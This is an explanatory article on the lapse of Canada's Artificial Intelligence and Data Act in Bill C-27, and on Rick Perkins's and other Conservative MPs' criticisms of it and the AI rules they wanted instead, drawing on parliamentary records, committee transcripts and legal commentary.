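# Rick Perkins on the death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and the AI rules Conservatives wanted instead

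## The bill, its end in January 2025 and Perkins's role

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the Canadian government's first attempt at a general law on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, the Liberal minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which dealt mostly with consumer privacy. A House committee was still working on the bill when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, and it lapsed along with the government's other unfinished bills. Rick Perkins, the Conservative member of Parliament (MP) who spoke for his party on Champagne's department, blamed the Liberals for the failure, but Liberal and New Democratic MPs gave different accounts.

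### Perkins's offices

Perkins represented South Shore—St. Margarets, a riding (electoral district) in Nova Scotia, from September 2021 until he lost the seat in the general election of 28 April 2025. He had worked for a minister in Brian Mulroney's government in the 1980s and early 1990s, and then in financial services and retail. His first Conservative front-bench assignment was fisheries. In October 2022 the party's new leader, Pierre Poilievre, moved him to industry, and the Conservative Party of Canada's *Pierre Poilievre announces inflation busting Conservative shadow cabinet* lists him as Shadow Minister for Innovation, Science and Industry. A shadow minister, or critic, is an opposition MP assigned to follow a minister's department and speak for their party on it.

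Bill C-27 was already four months old by then. The new post also came with a seat on the committee that would study it, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee). Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023) lists Perkins as a vice-chair as of January 2023, under a Liberal chair, Joël Lightbound. Perkins was therefore both his party's spokesman on the bill and one of the MPs responsible for amending it.

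### Three acts in one bill

Two of the three acts in Bill C-27 revived proposals from Bill C-11 of November 2020, which died when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021, according to the *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a briefing for parliamentarians (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022). The third act, AIDA, was new.

Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, would have replaced the privacy rules that had governed Canadian businesses since 2000. It gave the federal Privacy Commissioner power to issue orders and to recommend penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher. Part 2 created a privacy tribunal of three to six members, all cabinet appointees, who would hear appeals from the commissioner's decisions and decide whether to impose the penalties. Part 3 was AIDA. (A fourth part dealt only with the date on which the bill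 would take effect.)

### What AIDA required

According to the Library of Parliament, AIDA applied only to the private sector, and only to AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. It excluded federal government institutions, as well as any product or service under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Within those limits, it covered anyone who designed or developed an AI system, made one available or managed its operation, and anyone who processed data about human activities for those purposes.

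The first duty was one of classification. Whoever was responsible for a system had to assess whether it was a "high-impact system" and keep a record of the reasons. For a system below that threshold little else followed, apart from rules on handling anonymized data. For a high-impact system, the developer or operator had to:

- establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output;
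- monitor whether people followed those measures and whether they worked;
- publish a plain-language description of the system, its uses, its outputs and the mitigation measures;
- notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm".

"Harm" covered injury to a person's body or mind, damage to that person's property, and financial loss. Only harm to individuals counted, so damage to a community or an election did not qualify in itself. "Biased output" meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that unjustifiably disadvantaged someone on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits.

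The first text of the bill, from June 2022, would have required companies to classify their systems but did not define which ones were high-impact. Cabinet was to set the criteria later by regulation, meaning binding rules made under the act without a new vote in Parliament. Cabinet would also have decided what counted as material harm, what could justify a biased output, how companies were to carry out their assessments, what form their mitigation measures had to take, and when the act would take effect.

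The bill put the minister, by default the minister of industry, in charge of enforcement. The minister could demand a company's records and, with reasonable grounds to suspect a contravention, order an audit at the company's expense. The minister could then order the company to fix any problems the auditor found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or offering it. An order filed in the Federal Court would be enforceable as an order of that court. The position of AI and Data Commissioner was much weaker than its title suggests. The minister could appoint a senior department official to the position and delegate powers to that person, except the power to make regulations.

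*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the bill's text, including the maximum penalties. These depended on the offence, whether the offender was an organization or an individual, and whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment (the more serious route) or by summary conviction.

| Offence | Offender | Maximum on indictment | Maximum on summary conviction |
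|---|---|---|---|
| Breaching the act's main duties, or obstructing or misleading officials or auditors | Organization | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $5 million or 2%, whichever is greater |
| Same | Individual | Fine at the court's discretion | $50,000 |
| Using illegally obtained personal information for AI; knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that causes serious harm; releasing one to defraud the public | Organization | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $20 million or 4%, whichever is greater |
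| Same | Individual | Fine at the court's discretion, prison of up to five years less a day, or both | $100,000, prison of up to two years less a day, or both |

For a large technology company, the percentage would have set the maximum fine, because 3% of revenue exceeds $10 million once revenue passes about $333 million. A company charged with breaching the main duties could have avoided conviction by showing due diligence. AIDA also allowed administrative penalties, which would not have needed a criminal prosecution, but it left their amounts to regulations too.

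### The amendments of November 2023

Champagne told the industry committee in September 2023 that the government would consider changes, and the committee asked to see them in draft. He sent the full text of the changes to AIDA on 28 November 2023, in a letter with annexes from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). He wrote that the most consistent request from stakeholders and parliamentarians had been for more clarity.

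The main change was a definition. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class on a list attached to the act. The list had seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide a service to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. processing biometric information to identify people (other than to authenticate them with their consent) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
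4. moderating content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, or deciding how prominently to present it;
5. health care and emergency services, except for medical devices, which Health Canada already regulated;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals in proceedings before them;
7. helping police and other peace officers to carry out their law enforcement duties.

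Cabinet could still add, change or delete a class by regulation, but it would first have to consider four factors, including the severity of the possible harm and whether another law already covered the use adequately.

The government also added a category missing from the 2022 text, the "general-purpose system", which was designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields, including ones its developers had not contemplated. That describes the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months after Champagne tabled the bill. Before putting such a system on the market, a company would have to assess its foreseeable harms, test its safeguards and have a third party assess its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have to make "best efforts" to let the public recognize the output as AI-generated. The operator of any AI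 system that a person might reasonably mistake for a human being would have to make sure the system identified itself.

The amendments replaced the single set of duties for anyone "responsible" for a system with separate duties for those who built machine learning models for high-impact systems, those who put the finished systems on the market and those who ran them. The duties would begin only when a model or system reached the market or went into use, so they would not cover research and development. An operator who found that a system had caused serious harm would have to report to the commissioner and shut the system down until better safeguards were in place.

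Critics had objected that a department responsible for promoting the AI industry should not also police it. The amendments would have let the commissioner enter business premises, copy data, test systems and conduct audits, and would have required the commissioner to refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. But the commissioner would have remained an official of the same department, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to change or withdraw a system.

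These substantial changes directly addressed the complaint about the missing definition. They did much less to reduce the reliance on regulations. The phrase "in accordance with the regulations" appears throughout the new text, and cabinet or the minister would still have to set the details of testing, human oversight and record-keeping.

### From tabling to prorogation

The bill had its first reading, the formal tabling of a bill, on 16 June 2022, according to the official record, Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*. Some accounts put its introduction in November 2022, when the main debate on it began.

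At second reading, MPs debate a bill's principle and vote on whether to send it to committee. Before that vote, opposition MPs asked the Speaker to separate AIDA from the privacy acts. Perkins argued that Parts 1 and 2 concerned privacy protection and had nothing to do with regulating a new industry. The Speaker largely sided with him in a ruling on 28 November 2022, which is available in full on openparliament.ca (2022), a website that republishes the House's debates. The Speaker found only one cross-reference between AIDA and the rest of the bill, a shared definition of "personal information", and ordered two votes. The three acts still proceeded as one bill.

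On 24 April 2023, MPs passed the privacy parts of Bill C-27 at second reading by 205 to 109, and AIDA by 203 to 112. openparliament.ca's *2nd reading of Bill C-27* shows that the Liberals, the New Democratic Party (NDP), the Bloc Québécois and the Greens voted for the privacy parts and the Conservatives voted against. In June 2023, before the committee had begun its study, Perkins spoke for a motion to divide the bill into three, as recorded in openparliament.ca's *Instruction to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, but the bill was not divided.

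The industry committee held 34 meetings on the bill, the first on 26 September 2023 and the last exactly a year later. It heard witnesses and in 2024 began clause-by-clause study, in which members debate, amend and vote on each clause in turn, but it did not finish. On 10 December 2024 the NDP's Brian Masse told the House that the bill had attracted more than 240 amendments and that the committee could not get past the privacy tribunal in Part 2. His speech, in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024), is partisan and blames both Liberals and Conservatives, but the official record confirms that the bill never left committee. Masse was moving another motion to let the committee separate AIDA from the privacy acts. The time for routine business ran out that afternoon with the debate unfinished, and the session ended less than four weeks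 later.

### What prorogation did to the bill

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the Governor General had agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a session without ending the Parliament, so MPs keep their seats. According to *The Parliamentary Cycle*, from the House of Commons of Canada's procedural manual, bills that have not received royal assent are "entirely terminated", and the government must reintroduce any it wants back as though they had never existed. Most bills from individual MPs are an exception and carry over to the next session, but C-27 was a government bill. Committees also cease to exist, and their chairs and vice-chairs, including Perkins, lose their posts.

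At the start of a new session, the House can reinstate a bill from the previous session at the stage it had reached, either by unanimous consent or by passing a motion after notice and debate. Governments have done this many times, although a Speaker's ruling in the House of Commons of Canada's *The Legislative Process / Miscellaneous* calls it "an extraordinary procedure". For C-27, unanimous consent would have required the Conservatives to agree, and they had opposed the bill from second reading onward. A motion would have needed a majority and time in the House while the government was changing its leader.

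Lawyers who followed the bill did not expect it to be reinstated or quickly reintroduced. *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025), a note from the Canadian law firm Fasken, called the chance of reinstatement "remote" in the political climate at the time. It said a cybersecurity bill that had lapsed the same day might return unchanged, since it was further along and had support across parties. C-27 was unlikely to do so, in Fasken's view, because of the controversy over AIDA, despite broad agreement that the privacy law needed reform. Another firm, Blakes (2025), saw no sign of a quick reintroduction with an election expected that year. The election was held on 28 April. Dissolving Parliament for a general election ends all business before the House, so any new AI bill would have to start from first reading.

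## Who was responsible for the bill's failure

Perkins criticized the government's handling of the bill in Parliament in 2023 and 2024, before anyone knew how it would end. Other Conservatives made parts of the same case, sometimes more bluntly. Together they complained that the Liberals had written AIDA without consulting the public, had refused to separate it from the privacy acts, and had then stalled their own bill. Perkins's account has to come from Parliament because two news reports from after prorogation do not include it. The Logic (2025) reported on an interview he gave eight days after prorogation, but the article is about his party's plans for business subsidies and the tax code. A Canadian Press story of 17 January 2025 on the lost bills, which Ottawa Business Journal republished, does not quote him.

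### Consultation on AIDA

Many others shared the Conservatives' criticism of the government's consultation. Perkins told the House on 15 June 2023 that the government had modestly rewritten its 2020 privacy bill and "bolted on" an unrelated AI act. With separate bills, he argued, Parliament could have studied, amended and consulted on each of them properly, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214*. Ryan Williams, the Conservative MP for Bay of Quinte, went further on 30 November 2023, saying that public consultation on AIDA "did not happen", according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259*.

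Kevin Lamoureux, parliamentary secretary to the government House leader, had already given the Liberal answer in the June debate: "We have consulted extensively." But he was defending Bill C-27 as a whole, and the privacy acts had a much longer history than AIDA. In January 2025, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the International Association of Privacy Professionals that C-27 was the product of considerable consultation and that a new government should not start from scratch. But she said any new version should leave out AIDA so that privacy reform could move faster.

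Most of the outside evidence on AIDA itself supports Williams. Barry Sookman, senior counsel at the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, told the IAPP that critics had "heavily castigated" the government for introducing the bill with no public consultation. The law professor Michael Geist had made the same objection in testimony to the industry committee, published on openparliament.ca, and added that the government had then drafted its generative AI guardrails in private over a summer. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, an article in the journal *Data & Policy*, lists insufficient public consultation among AIDA's four main problems.

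Accounts differ on whether the government consulted industry before introducing the bill. The law firm McInnes Cooper, in Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, wrote that there was no significant consultation with either industry or civil society. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, cites government records as showing that officials developed AIDA mostly behind closed doors with a selective group of industry representatives. If so, the government consulted some of industry but not the public. Civil society organizations and individuals made much the same charge in a letter that the Conservative MP Brad Vis read to the House on 21 May 2024. The letter, as quoted on openparliament.ca, asked the committee to recommend sending AIDA back for full public consultation, and said the industry department should not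 lead that work alone.

Attard-Frost counts 137 witnesses and 113 written briefs in the parliamentary committee's study of the bill. The committee received this input after the government had drafted the bill, and several of the briefs complained about that. The Assembly of First Nations told the committee that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations while it wrote the act. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the government to rethink the legislation from the standpoint of human, labour and privacy rights.

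Williams also said in his speech of 30 November that he had asked witnesses at the committee about three weeks earlier to rate AIDA from one to ten, and that six out of seven gave it a one. This is a poor result for the government, but it is weak evidence, because seven witnesses are about 5% of the total and they gave their ratings before Champagne sent the committee the full text of his amendments on 28 November. The ratings also don't show what the witnesses wanted instead. The unions and human rights groups that criticized AIDA wanted stronger protection, whereas Perkins had warned in June that the bill would drive investment and jobs out of Canada.

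The charge that the amendments came late is easier to check. The committee began hearing witnesses on a text that Champagne had already said he would change. The argument over what he had promised ran into October, when opposition members voted down a Liberal attempt to adjourn the debate, six to five, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. An opposition member who was neither a Conservative nor a New Democrat called those parties' concerns "entirely legitimate" and urged the government members to hand over the documents, according to openparliament.ca. The full text of the amendments arrived two months into the hearings.

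A month later, Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, doubted that the committee had enough time left to study the new version properly. The Canadian Union of Public Employees asked for more time to analyse it. Attard-Frost calls the amendments "too little too late". But C-27 stayed in committee for thirteen months after the amendments arrived, so their lateness alone does not explain why the bill never left committee.

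### The attempts to split the bill

When the Conservatives asked the House in June 2023 to divide the bill into three, Perkins argued that MPs deserved to study and vote on its parts separately, since its 120 pages affected every person and business in the country. He also said the government would have more success if it introduced such measures one at a time.

Lamoureux found this "somewhat comical". He thought the Conservatives wanted three bills so that they could filibuster all three, and he pointed out that their motion had displaced a child care bill that the government wanted to pass that day. Yves Perron of the Bloc Québécois also called the motion a delaying stunt, but he blamed the government too, for managing its timetable badly and talking too little to the other parties. Perkins did not entirely deny the charge. He replied that what the government saw as manoeuvring was a democratic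 effort to stop "bad legislation".

The Conservatives tried again on 30 November 2023, two days after the AIDA amendments arrived. Williams's new motion would have allowed, but not required, the committee to divide the bill in two. Bill C-27A would have contained the consumer privacy act and the privacy tribunal act, and Bill C-27B would have contained AIDA. Michelle Rempel Garner, the Conservative MP who seconded the motion, reminded the House that ChatGPT had come out exactly a year earlier. She said the government had written AIDA before that, and that debating it was like debating rules for scribes after the printing press had arrived. She wanted the government to consult civil society, universities and industry again, and to coordinate with countries that were further along.

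She said she would like the House to agree and put the matter to a vote, then moved "That the debate be now adjourned". A Conservative colleague requested a recorded vote, which took about 45 minutes, and the motion lost 203 to 112. The name lists in the House of Commons' *Journals No. 259* (2023) show that the Liberals, the NDP and the Bloc voted against it.

Lamoureux accused the Conservatives of playing games to hold up a bill they opposed. Rempel Garner answered that he had misunderstood the procedure and that adjourning the debate would have let the House vote on the split. She seems to have been wrong, because a motion to adjourn a debate postpones it without bringing the main question to a vote. This had happened that same morning, when Lamoureux moved to adjourn a debate on a finance committee report about a bank merger. His motion passed by 174 to 143, and the House went on to Williams's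 motion without voting on the report. Williams complained that the government had shut down debate.

Rempel Garner's motion would not have split the bill, and it used up time. That does not prove she meant to cause delay, since she may have misunderstood the rule. The Liberals prevented a vote on the split. Lamoureux moved that the House proceed to the orders of the day, its scheduled business, and his motion passed by 171 to 145. The NDP voted with the government, and the Bloc voted with the Conservatives.

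The Liberal suspicion had some basis. On the same day, Andrew Scheer, the Conservative House leader, gave notice of further motions to instruct committees. One, listed by the House of Commons, would have let a committee travel around Canada for up to 25 sitting days to hear testimony on a cybersecurity bill, which gave reason to doubt that the Conservatives were trying to speed up legislation. But other parties came to see merit in dividing C-27. Brian Masse, the NDP's member on the committee, voted with the government to end the debate in November 2023, but in December 2024 he moved the same two-way split himself.

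Perkins's side was therefore right that the government refused to separate AI from privacy until it was too late, though the government needed NDP votes to block the split. It is less clear that separation would have saved any of the legislation. The dispute that later stopped the committee was about the privacy tribunal, and Williams's motion would have kept the tribunal in the same bill as the privacy act, so Bill C-27A would have run into the same deadlock. That deadlock would no longer have held up AIDA, but the Conservatives wanted the government to redraft AIDA, not to pass it sooner.

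### The tribunal deadlock and the meeting of 26 September 2024

By the autumn of 2024 the committee was still on clause 2 of the bill, which contained the whole of the consumer privacy act. It had stopped at a Conservative amendment, CPC-9. Perkins said the amendment would give the tribunal's proposed powers to the Privacy Commissioner, and a company that disagreed with the commissioner's ruling would go straight to court. He thought the tribunal was an added layer of bureaucracy, like the tribunal that hears competition cases. In June 2023 he had also objected that only three of its six members would need to know anything about privacy law, though he acknowledged that the law firms he had asked disagreed about whether the tribunal would slow cases down or speed them up.

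The Bloc and the NDP did not want the tribunal either. The three opposition parties had six votes on the committee against five for the Liberals, whose sixth member was the chair and did not normally vote. The government would probably have lost a vote on CPC-9, which gave the Liberals a reason to keep talking, and Perkins said they did.

On 23 September the committee agreed to set Bill C-27 aside for two weeks of hearings on credit card practices. Under the motion, it would return to the bill on 21 October and continue without interruption until it finished (House of Commons, 2024). Perkins said the Liberals had suggested the pause to sort out their problems with the tribunal. The transcript is consistent with his account, since the member who proposed the schedule could also say when the minister could appear (House of Commons, 2024). Ryan Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary,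 later described the pause as a chance to negotiate behind the scenes.

Meeting 136, the committee's last on the bill, took place three days later, on 26 September 2024. Joël Lightbound, the Liberal chair, welcomed the departmental officials who had come to answer questions and told them he had little hope that anyone would ask any. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2024), Perkins began with a motion to obtain documents about a federal clean technology fund, which passed six to five. The committee then spent about five minutes on CPC-9. Masse suggested leaving it until the government came back with a new position, and Perkins took the opportunity to propose a study of electric vehicle subsidies. That debate took over an hour, and the chair sent the officials home before it ended. The Bloc and the NDP joined the Liberals to defeat the proposal seven to four.

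Only then did Perkins turn to Champagne. The minister had told reporters in Montreal the day before that the opposition parties had spent more than a year doing everything they could to slow the bill down. Rempel Garner read his remarks to the committee from the newspaper *La Presse*, in her own translation. Perkins's motion, which openparliament.ca reproduces in full, asked the committee to state its disagreement with the minister and to have its clerk write to him, requesting that his members stop their filibuster. It gave two grounds:

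- Champagne had delayed the bill for a year by leaving it on the Order Paper, the official list of House business, and so prevented its consideration at second reading;
- Liberal members had filibustered five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings to block amendments that the Privacy Commissioner had recommended.

Perkins's claim of a year's delay is an exaggeration. The main debate at second reading began about five months after the government introduced the bill, and the vote came ten months after introduction. Perkins was more accurate in June 2023, when he told the House that the government had held the bill back for "about six months". It was still fair to blame the government, because it decides when to call its own bills. The committee did not receive the bill until the second reading vote, so it cannot have caused any delay in the first ten months.

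Turnbull did not dispute that there had been five meetings, but said "It was not a filibuster," according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He accepted that the committee had reached an impasse, but said that members of all parties had been asking officials for clarification and disagreeing vigorously about the answers. In his view, the committee had improved the bill methodically until it got to the tribunal.

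Masse mostly sided with Perkins. He said that whether people called it a filibuster or extensive questioning, it was true that "the government side has been delaying", and that Champagne had been "fast and loose" in blaming others before. Masse's account carries more weight than Perkins's own because the NDP had voted for the bill at second reading and Masse still wanted to save its privacy provisions. But he was also unhappy with the Conservatives. He had not seen the minister's remarks and did not want to vote on the motion that day, and he was disappointed that the committee's progress had been derailed again just as a compromise on the tribunal seemed possible.

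Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc thought everyone was blocking the bill. He agreed with the facts in Perkins's motion, and said the government had given Turnbull an almost impossible task by asking him to create a tribunal that all three opposition parties opposed. But he also called that morning's debate on electric vehicles a filibuster. "It's everybody's fault and nobody's fault at the same time," he said. The electric vehicle debate probably did the bill little harm, since it was already on hold. Still, Perkins accused the Liberals of wasting the committee's time at the end of a meeting he had filled with other business.

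At an earlier clause-by-clause meeting, recorded on openparliament.ca, it was a Liberal MP, Jennifer O'Connell, who wondered aloud whether the Conservatives were filibustering when they complained about the bulk of the amendments and the rules for drafting them.

Turnbull moved to adjourn the debate on Perkins's motion and lost six to five. Garon said he had voted to continue only because the committee would otherwise have had the same argument at its next meeting. He then proposed that Perkins drop the motion in return for a letter urging the minister to be more careful in his public statements about the committee's work. Lightbound offered to write it as chair. Perkins withdrew the motion with unanimous consent, and the committee never voted on whether a filibuster had taken place.

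Masse also doubted that morning that the committee could "legitimately get to the AI stuff" at all. Even if Parliament lasted its full term, he thought there was probably not enough time to get that part through the Senate as well. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal AI researcher and a longtime supporter of AIDA, said while the committee was still reviewing the bill that it was "probably not going to go through", according to The Logic's *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is unfortunate*. The committee did not return to C-27 on 21 October or later, so its members never reached the clauses on artificial intelligence.

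### Other accounts of the failure

Constantine Karbaliotis, a privacy lawyer at nNovation, told the IAPP that delays in committee, meant to avoid giving the government a "win", had "much more to do with" the bill's failure than Trudeau's resignation did. Only the opposition would have had that motive, so he was in effect blaming Perkins's side, although he named no party and said that all of them were responsible for updating the privacy laws. His explanation fits the Conservatives' open wish to stop the bill, but it fits the tribunal dispute less well, because there the opposition parties had the votes to amend the bill and the Liberals had more to gain from delay.

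The IAPP also suggested a less partisan reason for the slow pace. In January 2024 the European Commission renewed its finding that Canadian privacy law was adequate, which lets companies send personal data from the European Union to Canada without extra safeguards. The Commission had expected C-27 to pass. After the renewal, members of Parliament may have felt less pressure to finish the bill.

Matt Hatfield, who runs the digital rights group OpenMedia, considered C-27 the biggest mess the government had left behind, according to The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead on the order paper as Parliament prorogued* (2025). The article attributes the standstill to partisan wrangling in committee. Attard-Frost puts more of the blame on the government, citing AIDA's unclear scope, the limited public participation in drafting it, and the government's failure to take responsibility for either.

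By the autumn of 2024, the House was an obstacle as well as the committee. National Magazine's *Death on the order paper* reports that few bills of any kind passed in that sitting because the Conservatives were filibustering in the House over an order to produce documents. Even if the tribunal talks had succeeded in October, C-27 would still have had to get past the filibuster and then pass the Senate.

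## What Conservatives wanted in an AI law

The Conservative Party had no formal position on AI regulation when Canadians voted in April 2025. Shortly before the election, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reviewed the parties' views and found only speeches and comments by Conservative MPs. It inferred that a Conservative government would probably narrow the reach of any AI law, spell out from the start how the law would work, or both. Perkins seems to have said nothing publicly about a replacement law between prorogation and the election. The best evidence of what he and his colleagues wanted is therefore what they said about AIDA from 2022 to 2024, mostly in criticizing it.

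Baker McKenzie credits its list of criticisms to several Conservative MPs led by Perkins, but its main quotations all come from one speech he gave in the House on 28 November 2022. According to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #136 of the 44th Parliament, 1st Session* (2022), he called AIDA a "massive overreach" and said promises to consult people on the regulations were "too little, too late". He spoke exactly a year before Champagne sent the committee his amendments, so some of the speech concerns problems the government later tried to fix.

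In the same speech, Perkins called AI "a valid area to legislate", provided that the bill had a goal and the government consulted people first. Minutes later, according to openparliament.ca, he told a Conservative colleague, Jeremy Patzer, that Canada needed some legal structure for AI, as other countries had. He cited a conflict in Azerbaijan in which, he said, AI had chosen all the targets and carried out the bombing without human intervention. AIDA would not have covered similar use by the Canadian military, because it excluded anything under the defence minister's control.

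### Definitions and duties in the act itself

Perkins's main demand was that Parliament should decide what the law covered. The original text of AIDA did not define high-impact systems, and he argued that the bill's lack of clarity would drive AI work to countries with clearer laws. He said neither the minister nor cabinet should ever be able to regulate something the law did not define.

According to openparliament.ca, another MP also criticized the definition of a high-impact system, telling the House it was a tautology because it meant a system that met "the criteria for a high-impact system" in regulations that did not yet exist.

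Perkins overstated how much the bill left undefined. He said it had no goals, but it stated two, which were to set common requirements for AI systems in interprovincial and international trade and to prohibit conduct that could seriously harm people. According to openparliament.ca, he told the House on 15 June 2023 that the minister would define artificial intelligence by regulation. The bill already contained a definition, which Perkins had summarized in his November speech.

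Barry Sookman, a lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, made the criticism more precisely when answering Perkins at the industry committee. He said that AIDA had no guiding principles, and that principles would influence both the regulations and their enforcement. openparliament.ca reports that he suggested borrowing some from a private member's bill in the United Kingdom, including transparency, risk mitigation, international competitiveness and a requirement that a regulation's burden be proportionate to its benefit.

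The government's November 2023 list of high-impact uses met much of Perkins's demand, but in April 2024 he called the amendments to AIDA "still very vague".

### A narrower law or a broader one

Baker McKenzie inferred that Conservatives wanted a narrower law, which fits Perkins's complaints about overreach but not what some of his colleagues said. In the June 2023 debate, Ryan Williams criticized AIDA for covering too little. He said it dealt with harm to individuals but left out collective harms such as threats to democracy, environmental damage and the reinforcement of inequality. He also objected that it applied mainly to the private sector and so missed high-impact government uses of AI.

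Another Conservative MP, Dan Albas, had made a similar point in November 2022. According to openparliament.ca, he said the government was holding companies accountable for "serious harm", which the bill did not define, while giving itself "the ultimate loophole" by exempting its own institutions. A law that met these objections would have been much broader than AIDA.

Williams also came closest to promising a replacement. He said a Conservative government would "table great legislation" that would make the most of AI and protect Canadians from harm, but he did not say what would be in it or when it would come. Two months earlier, his colleague Cheryl Gallant had told the House that Canada should not rush into AI legislation. She was willing to look at the European Union's work on its AI Act but not to commit to adopting it, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation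 Act, 2022* (2022). The party's MPs agreed that AIDA was a bad bill, but not on how much a better one should cover.

### The minister's powers and an independent regulator

Perkins said that under AIDA the minister could "make law, investigate violations, determine guilt and impose penalties" without going to Parliament, cabinet or any third party. This was partly wrong, because the bill gave cabinet many of the most important powers to make regulations and required a prosecution in court for the heaviest penalties. But the minister would have had wide enforcement powers while also running the department that promoted the AI industry, which Albas thought was too much for one minister. Sookman told the committee that the minister's powers were "an affront to Parliament", according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told* (2023).

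The evidence that Perkins wanted an independent AI regulator is weaker. Baker McKenzie says Conservatives were concerned about the independence of the AI and Data Commissioner, because an official who reported to the minister could face a conflict between economic development and protecting citizens. Perkins did not mention that commissioner in his speeches of November 2022 or June 2023.

Witnesses at the industry committee made the argument more fully. Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill University, told MPs on 7 December 2023 that a department that both promotes and regulates AI will favour commercial interests, and compared such a department to nuclear agencies with the same two roles. In her testimony, published by the House of Commons, she asked that several departments redraft AIDA together, outside the industry department. Andrew Clement of the University of Toronto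 also saw conflicts of interest in the roles of the minister and the commissioner.

Demanding an independent regulator would also have been awkward for Conservatives, who disliked new federal agencies. Perkins had opposed the privacy tribunal as a "middle man of bureaucracy". The Wire Report noted that his party also opposed the Digital Safety Commission, a regulator the Liberals proposed in their online harms bill. The Conservatives could have asked for an existing watchdog to oversee AI, but Perkins did not propose one.

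### Penalties and facial recognition

Perkins objected to "massive financial and jail penalties" for breaches that the bill left undefined, and said the penalties extended down to developers and university researchers. He was partly right about the fines, because a company could have faced a large one for breaching duties whose details would appear only in regulations.

He was less accurate about prison, which the act allowed only for offences described in the act itself. However, one of those offences depended on "serious harm", a term that Albas had complained was undefined. The 2023 amendments partly addressed the concern about researchers by leaving research and development outside the main duties.

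Facial recognition played a much smaller part in Perkins's case than Baker McKenzie's list suggests. The firm says Conservatives saw the combination of AI and facial recognition as a significant risk that AIDA did not address. Perkins gave it one sentence in his November 2022 speech: "The bill is silent on the use of facial recognition technology." He was discussing the privacy act at the time, not AIDA. A year later the government added biometric identification and police work to its list of high-impact uses. It is unclear whether these additions would have satisfied Perkins, because he had not said whether he wanted a ban, a consent requirement or something else.

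### What Perkins asked witnesses and officials

Perkins's committee questions show what he was thinking about, but they are weaker evidence of his position than his speeches are, because MPs often ask questions to test an idea or embarrass the other side.

On 7 December 2023, Perkins asked whether "any future legislation" should set out all the known levels of artificial intelligence, from software that does repetitive business tasks upwards (openparliament.ca, 2023). The question fits his wish for more definitions in the act. It also suggests that, nine days after the amendments arrived, he was already thinking about a law to replace AIDA.

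Two months later, on 7 February 2024, Perkins asked John Weigelt of Microsoft Canada whether to add a clause that would let the government "adjust based on computing power as time goes on". An earlier witness had told Perkins that the bill should let the government regulate AI according to computing power, with a view to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). Weigelt advised against the clause, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #109 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He said small models were becoming very powerful, so the law should be based on what a model can do. The clause would have given the government the kind of open-ended power that Perkins had criticized in AIDA, though he may only have been passing on the witness's suggestion.

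Perkins's best-known question, on 8 April 2024, concerned content moderation, the fourth class on the government's list. He read the class aloud and said it would let the government decide what content Canadians saw online. He also said that Simon Kennedy, the industry department's top official, had told a business audience in Toronto that the class was meant to tackle misinformation, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He then asked whether any country "besides China" had given its government the power to moderate online AI content.

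Mark Schaan, a senior official in the department, replied that the provision listed types of AI system that would be regulated, and that recommendation systems were getting a lot of attention in international forums. He did not name a country. According to openparliament.ca, Ryan Turnbull objected that the committee was supposed to be discussing an amendment that only added a "1" to the title of a schedule, and the chair agreed.

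The question's premise was not in the text. The class covered AI that platforms use to moderate or rank posts, and listing it would not have let officials remove or promote a post. It would have placed platforms under duties whose details the government could set by regulation, which might have influenced moderation indirectly. Perkins's colleague Bernard Généreux had the same worry. According to openparliament.ca, he asked witnesses whether the class went too far, because he thought it would let the department monitor social media.

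### Rempel Garner's proposals

Michelle Rempel Garner gave the fullest Conservative account of what should happen instead of AIDA. On 20 April 2023, four days before the second reading vote, she told the House to shelve AIDA and rethink Canada's approach in public, with input from industry and civil society. Like Perkins, she complained in her speech, recorded in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #181 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, that the bill would move decisions out of Parliament and behind closed doors. She also thought it focused on punishment and contained too little about Canada's place in an AI-driven economy.

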